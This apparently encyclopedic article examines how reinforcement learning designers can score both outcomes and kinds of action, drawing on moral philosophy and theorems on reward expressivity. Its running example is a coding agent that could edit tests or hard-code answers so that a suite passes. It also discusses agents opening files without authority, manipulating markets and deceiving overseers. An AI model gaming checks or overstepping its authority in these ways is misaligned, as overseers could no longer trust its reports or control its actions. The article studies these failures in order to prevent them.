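# Scoring both outcomes and kinds of action in the rewards of reinforcement learning agents

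## What it means to score outcomes and actions separately

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards behaviour that earns higher rewards. The reward usually depends on the result. For example, a game-playing program earns a point for winning, and a coding program earns one when its code passes a test. The designer may also want to penalise the program for lying, stealing or exceeding its authorisation, even when doing so worked. One way to do both is to keep two scores, one for the outcomes the program causes and one for the kinds of action it takes.

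### The parts of a reinforcement learning problem

The *agent* is the program that learns and acts, and its environment is everything it interacts with. At each step, the agent picks an *action* given the environment's *state*, or current condition. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a *reward*, a number that acts as a penalty when it is negative. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected *return*, the sum of rewards over time. *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) explains that the agent usually discounts later rewards so that they count less in its current choice. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps later adds 8.1 to the return.

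The standard model for this is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action. This restriction matters for rules of conduct because they can depend on the past. Whether an action breaks a promise depends on whether the agent made one earlier, so the state has to include a record of the promise.

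*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) sets out a general form of the reward, R(*s*, *a*, *s′*), which depends on the current state *s*, the action *a* and the resulting state *s′*. A designer can use this form to score outcomes, actions or both. For example, a reward of 10 whenever the tests pass in *s′* scores only the outcome, and a penalty of 1 whenever *a* changes a test file scores only the action. A reward of 10 for passing tests, given only if *a* did not change the test files, scores both.

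An *outcome signal* is a reward for the results an agent brings about, such as a finished task. An *act signal* is a reward or penalty for the kind of action taken, regardless of its results. Some kinds of action, however, are partly defined by a result. The standard example is killing, which requires a death. *Deontological Ethics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007) covers this example at length. Similarly, an agent has deleted a customer's records only if the records are gone afterwards. If the server refuses the delete command, the agent has only attempted a deletion. An act signal for deletion therefore has to depend on *s′*, the state after the action, to identify what the agent did, but it does not depend on anything that follows from the deletion.

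Tennant and colleagues define both kinds of signal for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect; a lone defector gets 4 and leaves the other with 1. Their utilitarian agent receives an outcome signal, the sum of the two payoffs: 6 for mutual cooperation, 5 when one player defects, and 4 when both do. Their deontological agent receives a fixed penalty for defecting against a partner who cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise. This penalty depends only on the agent's move and the partner's previous move, which the state records, and not on the payoffs. In their experiments, both agents learned to cooperate fully, given enough exploration and time. This is not very surprising, since cooperating always raises the total payoff by 1 and the two signals never strongly conflict.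 They would conflict in a case where the action with the highest outcome reward is forbidden.

### A coding agent and a failing test suite

Suppose a coding agent must make a failing test suite pass. The outcome signal is 10 if the suite passes and 0 otherwise. The agent can repair the code, which succeeds with probability 0.6; edit the tests so that they pass whatever the code does, which always succeeds; or stop and report that the suite still fails. A *norm* (a rule that forbids, permits or requires an action in given circumstances) forbids editing the tests. Each edit counts as one *violation*, so the act signal, written as a reward, would be −1.

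| Option | Expected outcome | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Honest repair | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0 |
| Editing the tests | 1 × 10 = 10 | 1 |
| Stopping and reporting | 0 | 0 |

An agent that maximises the outcome signal alone edits the tests, because that is worth 10, compared with 6 for honest repair and 0 for giving up. The learning is working correctly, so more training only makes this choice more reliable. Raising the prize to 100 doesn't help either, since the options are then worth 60, 100 and 0. An agent more likely to succeed at honest repair would narrow the gap, but even certain success would only make repair worth as much as cheating. The act signal alone is no better a guide to the task. It rules out editing the tests but doesn't distinguish honest repair from giving up, since both have 0 violations.

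Measuring the outcome properly can remove the incentive to edit the tests. If the designer keeps a copy of the original tests where the agent cannot reach it, and gives the reward of 10 only when those pass, editing the tests earns nothing and honest repair scores higher without an act signal. This is a good fix where it is possible, but it closes one shortcut at a time. The agent might next write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Some conduct also leaves no trace in the result. If an agent repairs the code perfectly after logging in with a password it had no authority to use, no inspection of the software will reveal the problem.

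Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, take the worry about outcome signals much further. They describe such signals as attractive because a designer could reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. But leaving the method open is also dangerous, because the space of possible strategies is vast and a capable agent may find extreme ones that score well. They prove that, under conditions they specify, maximising a fixed outcome-only reward leads to catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. The proof assumes that the agent has full knowledge of its environment and finds the best possible policy for its reward. No trained system is close to meeting those assumptions, so the theorem describes a limiting case. The less extreme failure in the table doesn't depend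 on any of them.

*Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) also provides some evidence from simulation. It tested several designs of search-and-rescue agent under a norm against entering hazardous areas. The two designs with no prohibitions in their decision rule broke the norm, and the utilitarian one, which took up rescue opportunities wherever it found them, broke it most often. The designs with the prohibition built in never broke it. Following the norm even seemed to help performance, since the rule-following agent completed its assigned tasks at a rate of 0.813, against 0.726 for an agent that pursued only the assigned task. But crossing a hazard also took extra time in those runs, so the norm steered the agent away from routes that were slow anyway. In the coding example, by contrast, following the norm lowers the expected outcome by 4 points.

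### Two distinctions from moral philosophy

Researchers often label the two kinds of score with terms from ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines consequentialism as the view that normative properties, such as whether an act is right or wrong, depend only on consequences. Deontological theories judge choices by other criteria, typically by whether they conform to a norm, and in their most familiar forms they hold that some choices are wrong however good their effects. A standard example is a surgeon who could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. A consequentialist who counts only the deaths must approve of the killing, but the familiar forms of deontology forbid it.

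The outcome signal is consequentialist, but the act signal is only partly deontological, because the agent is still told to maximise. *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020) treats a policy as a set of rules for all situations and points out that choosing the policy with the best expected outcomes has the same form as an MDP. An agent that maximises return likewise treats act penalties as a total to make as small as possible. Suppose that editing one test today would spare the coding agent from editing two tomorrow. The agent compares a penalty of 1 with a penalty of 2 (or 1.8, after discounting at 0.9) and edits the test today. On the deontological view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, this is a mistake, because each agent must obey the norm and may not break it once so that it is broken less often overall. Philosophers call the position that counts violations and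 minimises them the "utilitarianism of rights", and they class it as consequentialist. Adding an act signal therefore scores the kinds of action that deontology is concerned with, but doesn't by itself make the norms as strict as deontology does. How strict they are depends on how the designer combines the signals.

The line between act and outcome also depends on how the state is described. In Marklund and colleagues' coding example, the outcome is the whole stream of future observations, including logs. If the log records every change to a test file, a reward computed from the log can penalize test-editing and still formally be a reward for outcomes. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on the notation. The practical test is whether the score changes with the kind of action when the results the designer wanted are the same.

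The other borrowed distinction is between *deontic* terms, such as forbidden, permitted and required, and *evaluative* terms, such as good, bad, better and worse. Berker (2022), in *The Deontic, the Evaluative, and the Fitting*, lists five differences between the two families. He thinks perhaps the most obvious is that evaluative terms allow degrees and deontic terms don't. One result can be slightly or much better than another, but no action is "somewhat forbidden". Good and bad also have a neutral point between them, which forbidden and required lack.

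Deontic terms such as "required" and "forbidden" can be defined in terms of each other. An action is required exactly when omitting it is forbidden, so an agent can violate a norm by failing to act. If a norm requires the agent to report a security hole, the agent violates it by staying silent, and an act signal that only scans for bad commands will miss the violation. Evaluative terms such as "good" and "bad" are not related in this way, since doing something can be good even if not doing it wouldn't be bad.

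Berker's last difference is that whether an action is required or forbidden typically depends on what else the agent could have done, while its goodness does not. (Knoks and Slavkovik mistakenly reverse this entry when they reproduce his list.) A reward R(*s*, *a*, *s′*) is again like goodness, because the number it assigns to the action taken doesn't depend on the alternatives unless the designer includes them in the state.

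Knoks and Slavkovik argue that a reward is evaluative and a matter of degree, so it cannot by itself express a deontic term such as "right" or "wrong". A penalty of 1 for editing the tests means "worse by 1", and a gain of 2 elsewhere makes up for it. On their analysis, deontic terms come in only at the level of policies. An action is right by a given standard if it belongs to a policy that is optimal by that standard, so the standard needs its own reward function. They object on this ground to a 2019 system by Noothigattu and colleagues that taught a Pac-Man player to do well without eating ghosts. The reward behind its "constrained" policy mixed points for playing well with penalties for eating ghosts, and a mixed number gives no principled basis for calling a move right or wrong. It also causes a practical problem, because a low mixed score does not show whether the agent played badly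 or broke the rule. Separate records avoid this and are not hard to keep. The agent in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) maintains one running estimate of expected reward and another of expected violations.

### Where the idea came from, and the order of the work

The field of machine ethics, which studies how machines should behave towards people and other machines, grew quickly after a workshop in 2006 and for years relied mostly on logic. Reinforcement learning entered the field around 2016, with a paper by Abel, MacGlashan and Littman that Tennant and colleagues call seminal. In one of the paper's toy problems, an agent does not know whether the ethical thing is to bake people a cake or to kill them, and it does best by asking first. The paper assumed a single "true" ethical utility function, so it had no separate signal for scoring kinds of action.

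Much of the later work changed the reward. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, reviewed papers published before January 2024 and list 22 that altered the reward function and 8 that altered the policy function. They count a paper as deontological if it contains explicit norms, even when the agent then maximises a utility function, which is the loose borrowing described above. Safe reinforcement learning contributed engineering methods for keeping robots and self-driving cars out of harmful states while they learn, and with them the practice of treating limits on behaviour separately from the reward for the task.

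A designer who wants both signals first has to decide whether one reward number can represent both, because much of the later work is simpler if it can. The designer then writes the act signal as explicit rules or obtains it from a *judge*, a trained model that reads the agent's behaviour and scores it. To combine the two signals, the designer can add them with fixed weights, compare the possible trade-offs before choosing one, set a limit on violations, give the norms strict priority, or block forbidden actions outright. For the coding agent, the choice of method determines whether 4 extra points of expected outcome can justify one violation. Finally, the designer has to evaluate the agent with something other than the same two scores, since an agent with no recorded violations may have learned only to edit the tests where the act signal fails to detect it.

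## Whether a single reward number is enough

Most reinforcement learning algorithms maximise one number, so a designer with separate signals for outcomes and acts has good reason to combine them if no information that matters is lost. Since a reward can depend on the action as well as the result, one number can cover both. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) says that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Richard Sutton's broader *reward hypothesis* is that we can describe every goal or purpose as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. If "every goal" includes rules of conduct, the designer needs the act signal only as an input to that reward.

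### Rewriting duties as values

Moral philosophers have tried a similar merger. *Consequentialize This* (Brown, 2011) defines "consequentializing" as taking a theory that seems non-consequentialist and showing that it is a form of consequentialism. The usual method is to count the act itself as part of the outcome and give it a value. Under a duty not to lie, each person then treats her own lies as very bad, or as infinitely bad if the duty is absolute. James Dreier and Douglas Portmore, among others, defend this approach. Dreier claims that every plausible moral view has a consequentialist counterpart that reaches the same verdict on every act.

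The rewriting usually relies on *agent-relative* value, meaning value that differs from one agent to another. Suppose a second coding agent will edit two tests unless the first agent edits one. If the first agent loses a point for every edit by either agent, it will edit one test to prevent the other two edits. If it loses a point only for its own edits, it will leave the tests alone, as a duty not to edit tests would require. An act signal that counts only the agent's own violations is therefore already agent-relative.

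Philosophers disagree about whether agent-relative value is necessary. In *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, Howard argues against Portmore, Brown and others that a consequentialist theory can include constraints on each agent's own acts while valuing outcomes in the same way for everyone. In *Agent-neutral deontology*, Dougherty (2011) argues that some versions of deontology are not agent-relative. The disagreement matters little to a designer, who has to specify whose violations count in either case.

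Brown denies that the rewriting always works. He defines consequentialism precisely, starting from the idea that it maximises the good, and argues that several sorts of moral theory don't fit the definition. (If every theory did fit, consequentialism would have no content of its own.) For example, some theories allow moral dilemmas, in which every available option is wrong. But in a finite set of options, at least one has the highest value, and that option counts as right under a maximising theory. A reward function has the same limitation. If the coding agent could only edit a test or lie about one, the option with the smaller penalty would be optimal.

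Reinforcement learning also restricts how value can be assigned. A philosopher can assign any value to a whole course of events, but a reinforcement learning agent adds up rewards step by step and discounts the later ones. A penalty can therefore be offset by other rewards, and it counts for less the later it comes.

### One violation now or two later

An agent-relative penalty stops the agent from breaking a norm to prevent other agents' violations, but the agent may still break the norm to prevent its own later violations. In the earlier example, a coding agent must edit one test now or two at the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, editing now scores −1 and waiting scores −1.8, so the agent edits now.

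A heavier penalty makes no difference, since at 1,000 per edit the agent still chooses −1,000 over −1,800. It will edit one test now to avoid *n* edits *k* steps later whenever *n* × 0.9<sup>*k*</sup> is greater than 1. For two edits, this holds up to six steps ahead. The agent follows what Robert Nozick called the "utilitarianism of rights".

With a discount factor of 0.4, waiting scores −0.8, which is better than the −1 for editing one test now, so the agent leaves the tests alone at this step and edits two at the next. It waits because violations at the next step count for less than half as much, not because it has started to treat the norm as binding. If waiting led to three edits, it would score −1.2, and the agent would again edit one test now. When waiting leads to two edits, the agent's choice switches at a discount factor of 0.5.

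An agent that can always stop and report is rarely forced into such a trade, but a large enough outcome reward can lead it to make the same one. Suppose a test suite will fail tomorrow and getting it to pass is worth a reward of 10. The agent can guarantee a pass by editing one shared test file today or two separate files tomorrow. It can also attempt an honest repair, which succeeds with probability 0.6.

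| Course of action | Violations | Return at discount 0.9 | Return at discount 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit one file today | 1 | −1 + 9 = 8 | −1 + 4 = 3 |
| Edit two files tomorrow | 2 | 0.9 × (10 − 2) = 7.2 | 0.4 × (10 − 2) = 3.2 |
| Honest repair tomorrow | 0 | 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 | 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 |
| Stop and report | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent edits one file today when the discount factor is 0.9 and two files tomorrow when it is 0.4. It doesn't choose honest repair in either case. Lowering the discount factor also reduces the value of tomorrow's success from 9 to 4, which weakens the agent's incentive to do any task that takes time.

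A per-step prohibition limits the agent to actions that don't break the norm at the current step, whatever it expects to happen later. In the table, this removes both kinds of editing and leaves honest repair as the best course at either discount factor. In the cornered case, the agent refuses to edit one test and then reaches a state with no permitted action. The designer has to decide what the agent does there. The agent may end up committing two violations instead of one, a result many deontologists would accept.

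A single number can imitate part of this. With a penalty of 4 per edit and a discount factor of 0.9, editing today is worth 5, so the agent chooses honest repair, which is worth 5.4. But no finite penalty stops the agent from making one edit to avoid two. An infinite penalty also fails, because it makes one edit as bad as two, and a policy with a one-in-a-million chance of editing scores as badly as one that always edits. A defender of consequentializing could make value relative to the time as well as the agent, so that only violations at the current step count. With a heavy penalty, this reproduces the prohibition, but it needs a discount factor of 0.9 for outcomes and 0 for violations. An ordinary return has only one discount factor, so the designer still has to treat the two signals separately.

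### What the theorems rule out

A fixed penalty per violation is the simplest way to build a single reward. Several theorems show how much a more elaborate one could achieve. Most concern *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the current step.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward in some environments. This holds whether a task is defined as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the agent must take a different action in each state.

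The coding agent can face a version of this. Suppose it writes first to a developer and then to a manager, and must report a failed test to exactly one of them. The state records only whom it is writing to. Let reporting to the developer add *x* to the return and reporting to the manager add *y*, compared with saying nothing. The two acceptable policies earn *x* and *y*, reporting to both earns *x* + *y*, and reporting to neither earns 0. For both acceptable policies to earn more than reporting to neither, *x* and *y* must be positive, but for them to earn more than reporting to both, *x* and *y* must be negative, so no Markov reward can rank both acceptable policies above the other two.

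The problem disappears if the state also records whether the agent has already reported. The designer can then reward the first report and penalise a second. So this example supports describing the state better, but it doesn't show that the agent needs two signals. Many norms about promises, consistency and repeated requests have the same structure.

Abel and colleagues also tested randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. This shows that the failures are not confined to contrived cases, though random sets are a poor guide to the norms that designers care about. More useful for designers, the paper also gives an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or establishes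 that none exists, provided that the environment is finite and the designer knows it fully. A task can also have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) treat a task as a ranking of all possible policies, which the designer produces by applying a rule to the policies' expected returns under several reward functions. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce this ranking only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. Outside a few degenerate cases, a single Markov reward therefore cannot express a rule that gives one reward strict priority over another, or one that maximises one reward while keeping another above a threshold.

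The coding agent shows why a single reward number cannot reproduce strict priority. Suppose the designer wants fewer expected violations first and uses outcomes only to break ties. The ranking is then honest repair, stopping, editing. With a penalty of 11 per edit, the three options score 6, 0 and −1, which is the right order. But a policy that edits the tests in 1% of runs and attempts honest repair in the rest has an expected outcome of 6.04 and 0.01 expected violations, so it scores 5.93 and ranks above stopping. Under strict priority it ranks below stopping, which has no violations. Raising the penalty leaves the same problem at lower rates of editing. At 1,000 per edit, a policy that edits in 0.1% of runs and attempts honest repair in the rest still scores higher than one that always stops.

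A single reward number can still make honest repair the best policy, as any penalty above 4 does. Skalse and Abate accept that a suitable Markov reward can make any one policy optimal if that policy always picks the same action in the same state. They rank all policies because training in a complex environment often doesn't find the best one, and the reward must then rank imperfect policies correctly. This seems right for trained agents, which rarely have a violation rate of exactly zero. By the same reasoning, the theorem matters less in a small problem that the designer can solve exactly.

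Their paper identifies another kind of rule relevant to conduct, about what an agent could do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". This rule doesn't require the agent to go back. A norm that the coding agent must always be able to undo its changes has the same form. In any one environment, a designer could in principle list the states from which undoing is impossible and penalise entering them, but making the list requires the detailed knowledge that reinforcement learning is supposed to do without. And unless the rule is trivial, no ordinary reward function expresses it in every environment.

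### When one number is sufficient

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the conditions under which a single reward is enough. It starts with a designer's preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between lotteries over histories. Because histories include actions, these preferences can cover conduct as well as results. A Markov reward, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, can represent the preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. The first four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard axioms of expected utility theory.

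| Axiom | What it requires | A preference that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The designer prefers one of any two options or is indifferent | No view on how much success makes up for a lie |
| Transitivity | Preferences don't run in a circle | Honest repair over stopping, stopping over editing, editing over honest repair |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option doesn't change their order | A limit on expected violations |
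| Continuity | Some mixture of the best and worst options is exactly as good as the middle one | Strict priority for avoiding violations |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same first step to two histories scales the difference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 | Reporting exactly once, when the state keeps no record of earlier reports |

Strict priority violates continuity because honest repair is better than stopping, but mixing in any chance of editing makes it worse than stopping, so no probability of editing makes the two equally good. The reporting rule violates the fifth axiom because an earlier report reverses the preference between reporting and silence, which multiplying by a factor from 0 to 1 can't do.

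The failure of independence is less obvious. Suppose the designer allows at most 0.5 expected violations and wants the best outcome within that limit. Honest repair, with an outcome of 6 and no violations, beats editing, which breaks the limit with 1 violation. Now let a fair coin decide whether the agent carries out its chosen option or stops. The honest mixture has an expected outcome of 3 and no violations. The editing mixture has an expected outcome of 5 and 0.5 violations, which is within the limit, so it now wins. Bowling and colleagues give an abstract example of the same reversal. (Limits of this kind can also make a randomised policy the best one.)

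Bowling and colleagues treat the axioms as requirements of rationality, so they conclude that a violation limit doesn't always fit their notion of a goal. Skalse and Abate regard such limits as ordinary tasks, and see the inability to express some of them as a weakness of scalar rewards. Both views are consistent with the mathematics. For a designer who wants a limit, whether it counts as a goal matters less than whether a single reward number can express it, because an agent trained on that number will not follow a limit that can't be expressed in it.

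The fifth axiom is easier to work around than the other four. When preferences satisfy only the first four, a reward can still represent them if it depends on the whole history, since the reward for each step can be whatever that step adds to the history's total value. In practice, the agent and the designer may be unable to store and process the entire history. Adding the relevant facts to the state often achieves the same thing with less storage and processing.

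### The dispute over "reward is enough"

Silver and colleagues' main hypothesis is that intelligence and its associated abilities arise from maximising reward in a rich environment. Their leading example is AlphaZero, a program that received +1 for winning a board game and −1 for losing, and developed new openings and tactics without separate rewards for them. They explicitly distinguish this from the reward hypothesis, which holds that one number can express whatever a designer wants, although they are often read as claiming that too. Even if they are right that a simple reward can produce an intelligent agent, the agent may not respect norms that the reward leaves out.

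*Reward is enough* (Silver and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that earns a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects and, to maximise this reward, learns to invent new technologies, build a pebble-collecting corporation and persuade people to help. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) responds that this example closely resembles a well-known thought experiment in AI safety, in which an agent told to make paperclips enslaves humanity and consumes all available resources. The paper also describes software that trades electricity for households. The software's main task is to keep the home comfortable and cut costs, but it shouldn't submit bluff bids or manipulate the market, even when doing so would increase its reward.

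Vamplew and colleagues accept that one reward may suffice for some abilities, such as learning and imitation. But they argue for keeping a *vector* of rewards, a list with one number for each objective, partly because they think a single number can't represent strict priorities. An agent that has learned about each objective separately can also switch policies when priorities change, whereas an agent that has seen only the sum has no record of its parts. When something goes wrong, people can use the vector to see what the agent gave up and what a different trade-off would have produced. They propose a cycle in which the agent computes policies for many trade-offs, people or software select one, and an overseer reviews the results and adjusts the choice.

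These are good reasons to keep two records, but weaker reasons to think that a vector reward makes an agent safe. The agent still has to choose one action, so some rule must combine the entries, and a bad rule can permit the same bluff bids. The paper offers arguments but no experiment comparing the two designs. Its long discussion of animals, which treats hunger, thirst and pain as separate objectives, is relevant to how intelligence evolved but is of little help in deciding how to enforce a norm. Vamplew and colleagues admit that a superhuman agent might deceive its overseers with either kind of reward.

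The theorems also qualify Silver and colleagues' claim that a scalar reward can represent aversion to risk. Someone averse to risk might prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Skalse and Abate prove that when the discount factor is at least 0.5, no new Markov reward can apply the standard risk-averse formulas to an existing return across all possible trajectories. An exception is possible where each state reveals everything that led to it, so the claim depends on what the reward function can observe. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes from such results that researchers should recognize the limits of scalar rewards and stay open to other ways of describing goals.

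### Verdicts and reasons

A preference that meets all of Bowling and colleagues' axioms can still lose information when the designer turns it into a number. Knoks and Slavkovik argue that a graded reward can't express "right" or "wrong", which depend on which policy is optimal under a given standard. If the standard is the act signal alone, honest repair and stopping are both right for the coding agent and editing is wrong, because only editing has violations. If the standard is the outcome minus 1 per edit, editing scores 9 and becomes the "right" action.

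Their definition has the same problem with adding up violations, however. When the agent must edit one test now or two at the next step, editing now is the optimal policy under the act signal, so it counts as right, even though it would be wrong under a strict prohibition. On their account, a separate moral reward is enough to make talk of right and wrong meaningful, but it doesn't make the norm a prohibition.

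The argument from degree is also limited, because a number can record a verdict. A designer can use a separate act signal with only two values, 0 for compliance and −1 for a violation, and treat every −1 as "forbidden". The signal becomes a matter of degree again once the designer adds it to the outcome reward, so the argument does support keeping the two signals separate until the agent decides.

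Knoks and Slavkovik's other argument is that a single reward doesn't show the separate reasons behind a verdict. They consider someone deciding whether to smoke or go for a run. Smoking gives immediate pleasure but damages health, while running is uncomfortable but healthy, yet a single reward assigns each option only one amount of goodness or badness. The same problem arises if the designer reads rewards as reasons, because a reward of −3 gives only one reason against an action even if the agent both lied and exceeded its authorisation.

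The loss matters when one reason outweighs another. In another of their examples, a person breaks a promise to meet a friend for dinner to save a drowning child. Saving the child is right, but the promise still explains why the person should apologise afterwards. If the designer keeps only a total, it will show that the rescue was worth more but won't record the broken promise. Using one signal for outcomes and one for acts doesn't solve this either, because lying and overstepping authority would share a number. The remedy is a vector with a separate entry for each norm. Knoks and Slavkovik favour such vectors for this reason, though they object to ranking the entries in the same order in every situation.

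Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, go further and write norms as logical formulas instead of rewards. They then search for the policy that earns the most reward while satisfying the formulas. Their example is a home care robot that earns reward for quickly reminding a person to take medication, helping with a shower and making breakfast. People expect breakfast to follow the shower on most days and medication to follow breakfast except on fasting days, and the person may linger over coffee. Makarova and Abbas argue that writing one reward for this mixture of obligations and permissions is "full of pitfalls". Their method guarantees only that the policy is the best among similar ones, and it doesn't yet handle conflicting norms.

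### A test for the designer

A designer can test whether one number is enough by comparing policies. In the coding example, one policy always stops and reports the failure. The other attempts honest repair but edits the tests in a fraction *p* of runs, so its expected outcome is 6 + 4*p*, with *p* expected violations. The designer starts with a high *p* and lowers it until the second policy seems as good as stopping. If that happens at 1 run in 100, the implied penalty is 4 + 6/0.01 = 604 per edit. A single reward can express the designer's preference if the same penalty also gives acceptable answers in comparisons with other outcomes and violation rates.

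If the designer prefers a policy that stops to one that edits tests, however rarely it edits them, no finite penalty can express that preference, and the norm against editing tests needs strict priority or a prohibition. If the designer accepts violations up to some rate but rejects any policy above it, the norm needs its own limit. In both cases, the agent needs separate signals for outcomes and violations during training.

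The designer should then consider whether the agent should make one edit now to avoid two at the next step. If the agent should refuse the first edit, the designer needs a per-step prohibition, even if the earlier comparisons produced a consistent penalty. When a norm depends on something the state leaves out, such as an earlier promise or report, the designer should add that fact to the state before adding another signal. A separate count of reports is a poor substitute because an agent that reports to both people half the time and to neither otherwise still averages one report. If someone will later have to explain the agent's failures or change the trade-off, the designer should record each signal separately, even when training uses only their sum.

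## Writing rules about actions as a reward signal

To train an agent on a rule such as "do not edit the tests", a designer has to assign a number to every action the agent might take. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) give a formula for this in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*. They define a moral value, such as honesty or civility, as a set of norms, N, paired with a function, E, that scores actions from −1 (strongly works against the value) to 1 (strongly promotes it). They include E because some good actions, such as giving to charity, are not duties, so a list of norms would leave them out.

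### From a norm to a number

Each norm produces a penalty of −1 when the agent does something prohibited, or when it could do something required and does something else. In all other cases the penalty is 0, and permissions never produce one. The act signal is the sum of two parts:

- R<sub>N</sub>(*s*, *a*) adds up the penalties from all norms for taking action *a* in state *s*.
- R<sub>E</sub>(*s*, *a*) = max(0, E(*a*)) rewards praiseworthy actions.

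For the coding agent, suppose that the designer prohibits editing tests and considers an honest report of failure highly praiseworthy.

| Option | E | R<sub>N</sub> | R<sub>E</sub> | Act signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest repair | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Editing the tests | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Stopping and reporting | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Without the praise for reporting, this is the act signal from the earlier examples.

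Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues discard negative values of E in the formula so that bad but permitted actions carry no penalty and the agent stays free to choose them. As a side effect, every violation of a norm carries the same penalty, so the agent loses 1 point for a prohibited action whether that action scores −0.1 or −1. The penalty is larger only if an action breaks more norms. If the designer adds a norm against changing files outside the task, the agent loses 2 points for editing a test. The size of a penalty therefore depends partly on how the designer divides up the rules.

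Requirements also need care, because they penalize the agent at every step where it could take the required action but doesn't. If the agent must report a failure and could do so at any time, it loses a point for each step it spends repairing the code instead. The designer can avoid this by limiting the requirement to certain states, such as the one just before the agent submits its work.

### The garbage game

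Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues illustrate the formula with a small game about civility. The learning agent walks to a destination and finds garbage in its way. It can throw the garbage aside or carry it to a bin, which takes longer. A second agent is walking nearby, and thrown garbage may hit it. The only norm prohibits hitting the other agent, so a hit scores −1. Using the bin has an E of 1, so it scores 1. Throwing the garbage where nobody is standing scores 0. The task reward is 20 at the destination and −1 everywhere else, and the discount factor is 0.7.

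| Policy | Task return | Total R<sub>N</sub> | Total R<sub>E</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncivil: throws the garbage regardless | 4.67 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Norm-following: never hits the other agent | 1.43 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Civil: always uses the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 0.24 |

Simple arithmetic reproduces these values. An agent that arrives after three steps has a task return of −1 − 0.7 − 0.49 + 20 × 0.343 = 4.67, and taking two more steps to use the bin reduces this to 0.59. The reward for using the bin comes after four steps, so it is worth 0.7<sup>4</sup> = 0.24 at the start. The −0.5 fits a throw that hits the other agent in half of the runs. The norm-following values fit an agent that uses the bin in half of the runs and arrives after four steps in the other half.

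The civil policy scores highest under the act signal. When that signal was weighted heavily enough relative to the task reward, a standard learning algorithm converged on the civil policy in fewer than 1,500 episodes. This is a good result for the formula, but the game is tiny and has only one norm.

The definition of "ethical" behind it is more questionable. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues call a policy ethical only if it breaks no norms and earns as much praise as possible. The norm-following policy therefore doesn't count as ethical, although it never does anything prohibited. They introduced E to account for good actions that are not duties, but under this definition an agent must perform those actions to count as ethical. In the coding example, the only ethical policy is to stop and report every time, since honest repair earns no praise. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues acknowledge that the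 definition seems too restrictive but say that their guarantees depend on it.

### What the soundness theorem assumes

The main guarantee is a theorem that if at least one ethical policy exists, every policy with the highest total act signal is ethical in this sense. To prove it, note that a policy with no violations and the most praise any policy can earn has the highest possible sum. Any other policy with the same sum must match it on both parts.

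The assumption fails when breaking a norm lets the agent perform more praiseworthy acts. Suppose the coding agent discovers that a fault has exposed two customers' data. Warning each customer is praiseworthy and scores 1, but the agent can find their addresses only in a file it has no authority to open. Opening the file scores −1 and the two warnings together score 2, so the total is 1, compared with 0 for leaving the file closed. If the warnings come at the next two steps and the discount factor is 0.9, the total is −1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 0.71. The agent opens the file at any discount factor above about 0.62.

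The theorem is still correct, but it doesn't apply here because no policy is best on both parts. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues compare their assumption to the principle that "ought implies can", but the assumption is stronger. The agent can obey the norm by leaving the file closed, but then it can't earn as much praise as a policy that breaks the norm.

Some people would want the agent to open the file. In that case the designer should write an exception for emergencies rather than rely on the sum, which would excuse the same violation for any two acts that each score 1. A penalty above 2 would prevent the violation here, but three warnings would outweigh a penalty of 2.5. The designer could also compare praise only among policies with no violations, which gives the norms strict priority.

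### Praise that an agent can repeat

Another weakness of rewarding good conduct is that an agent may be able to earn the reward repeatedly. If the coding agent earns 1 for each honest report of a failure and can file a report at every step, it can collect 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Honest repair, which ends the task, is worth only 6. Rewarding only the first report of each failure doesn't fully solve this, since the agent could break more tests just to report them.

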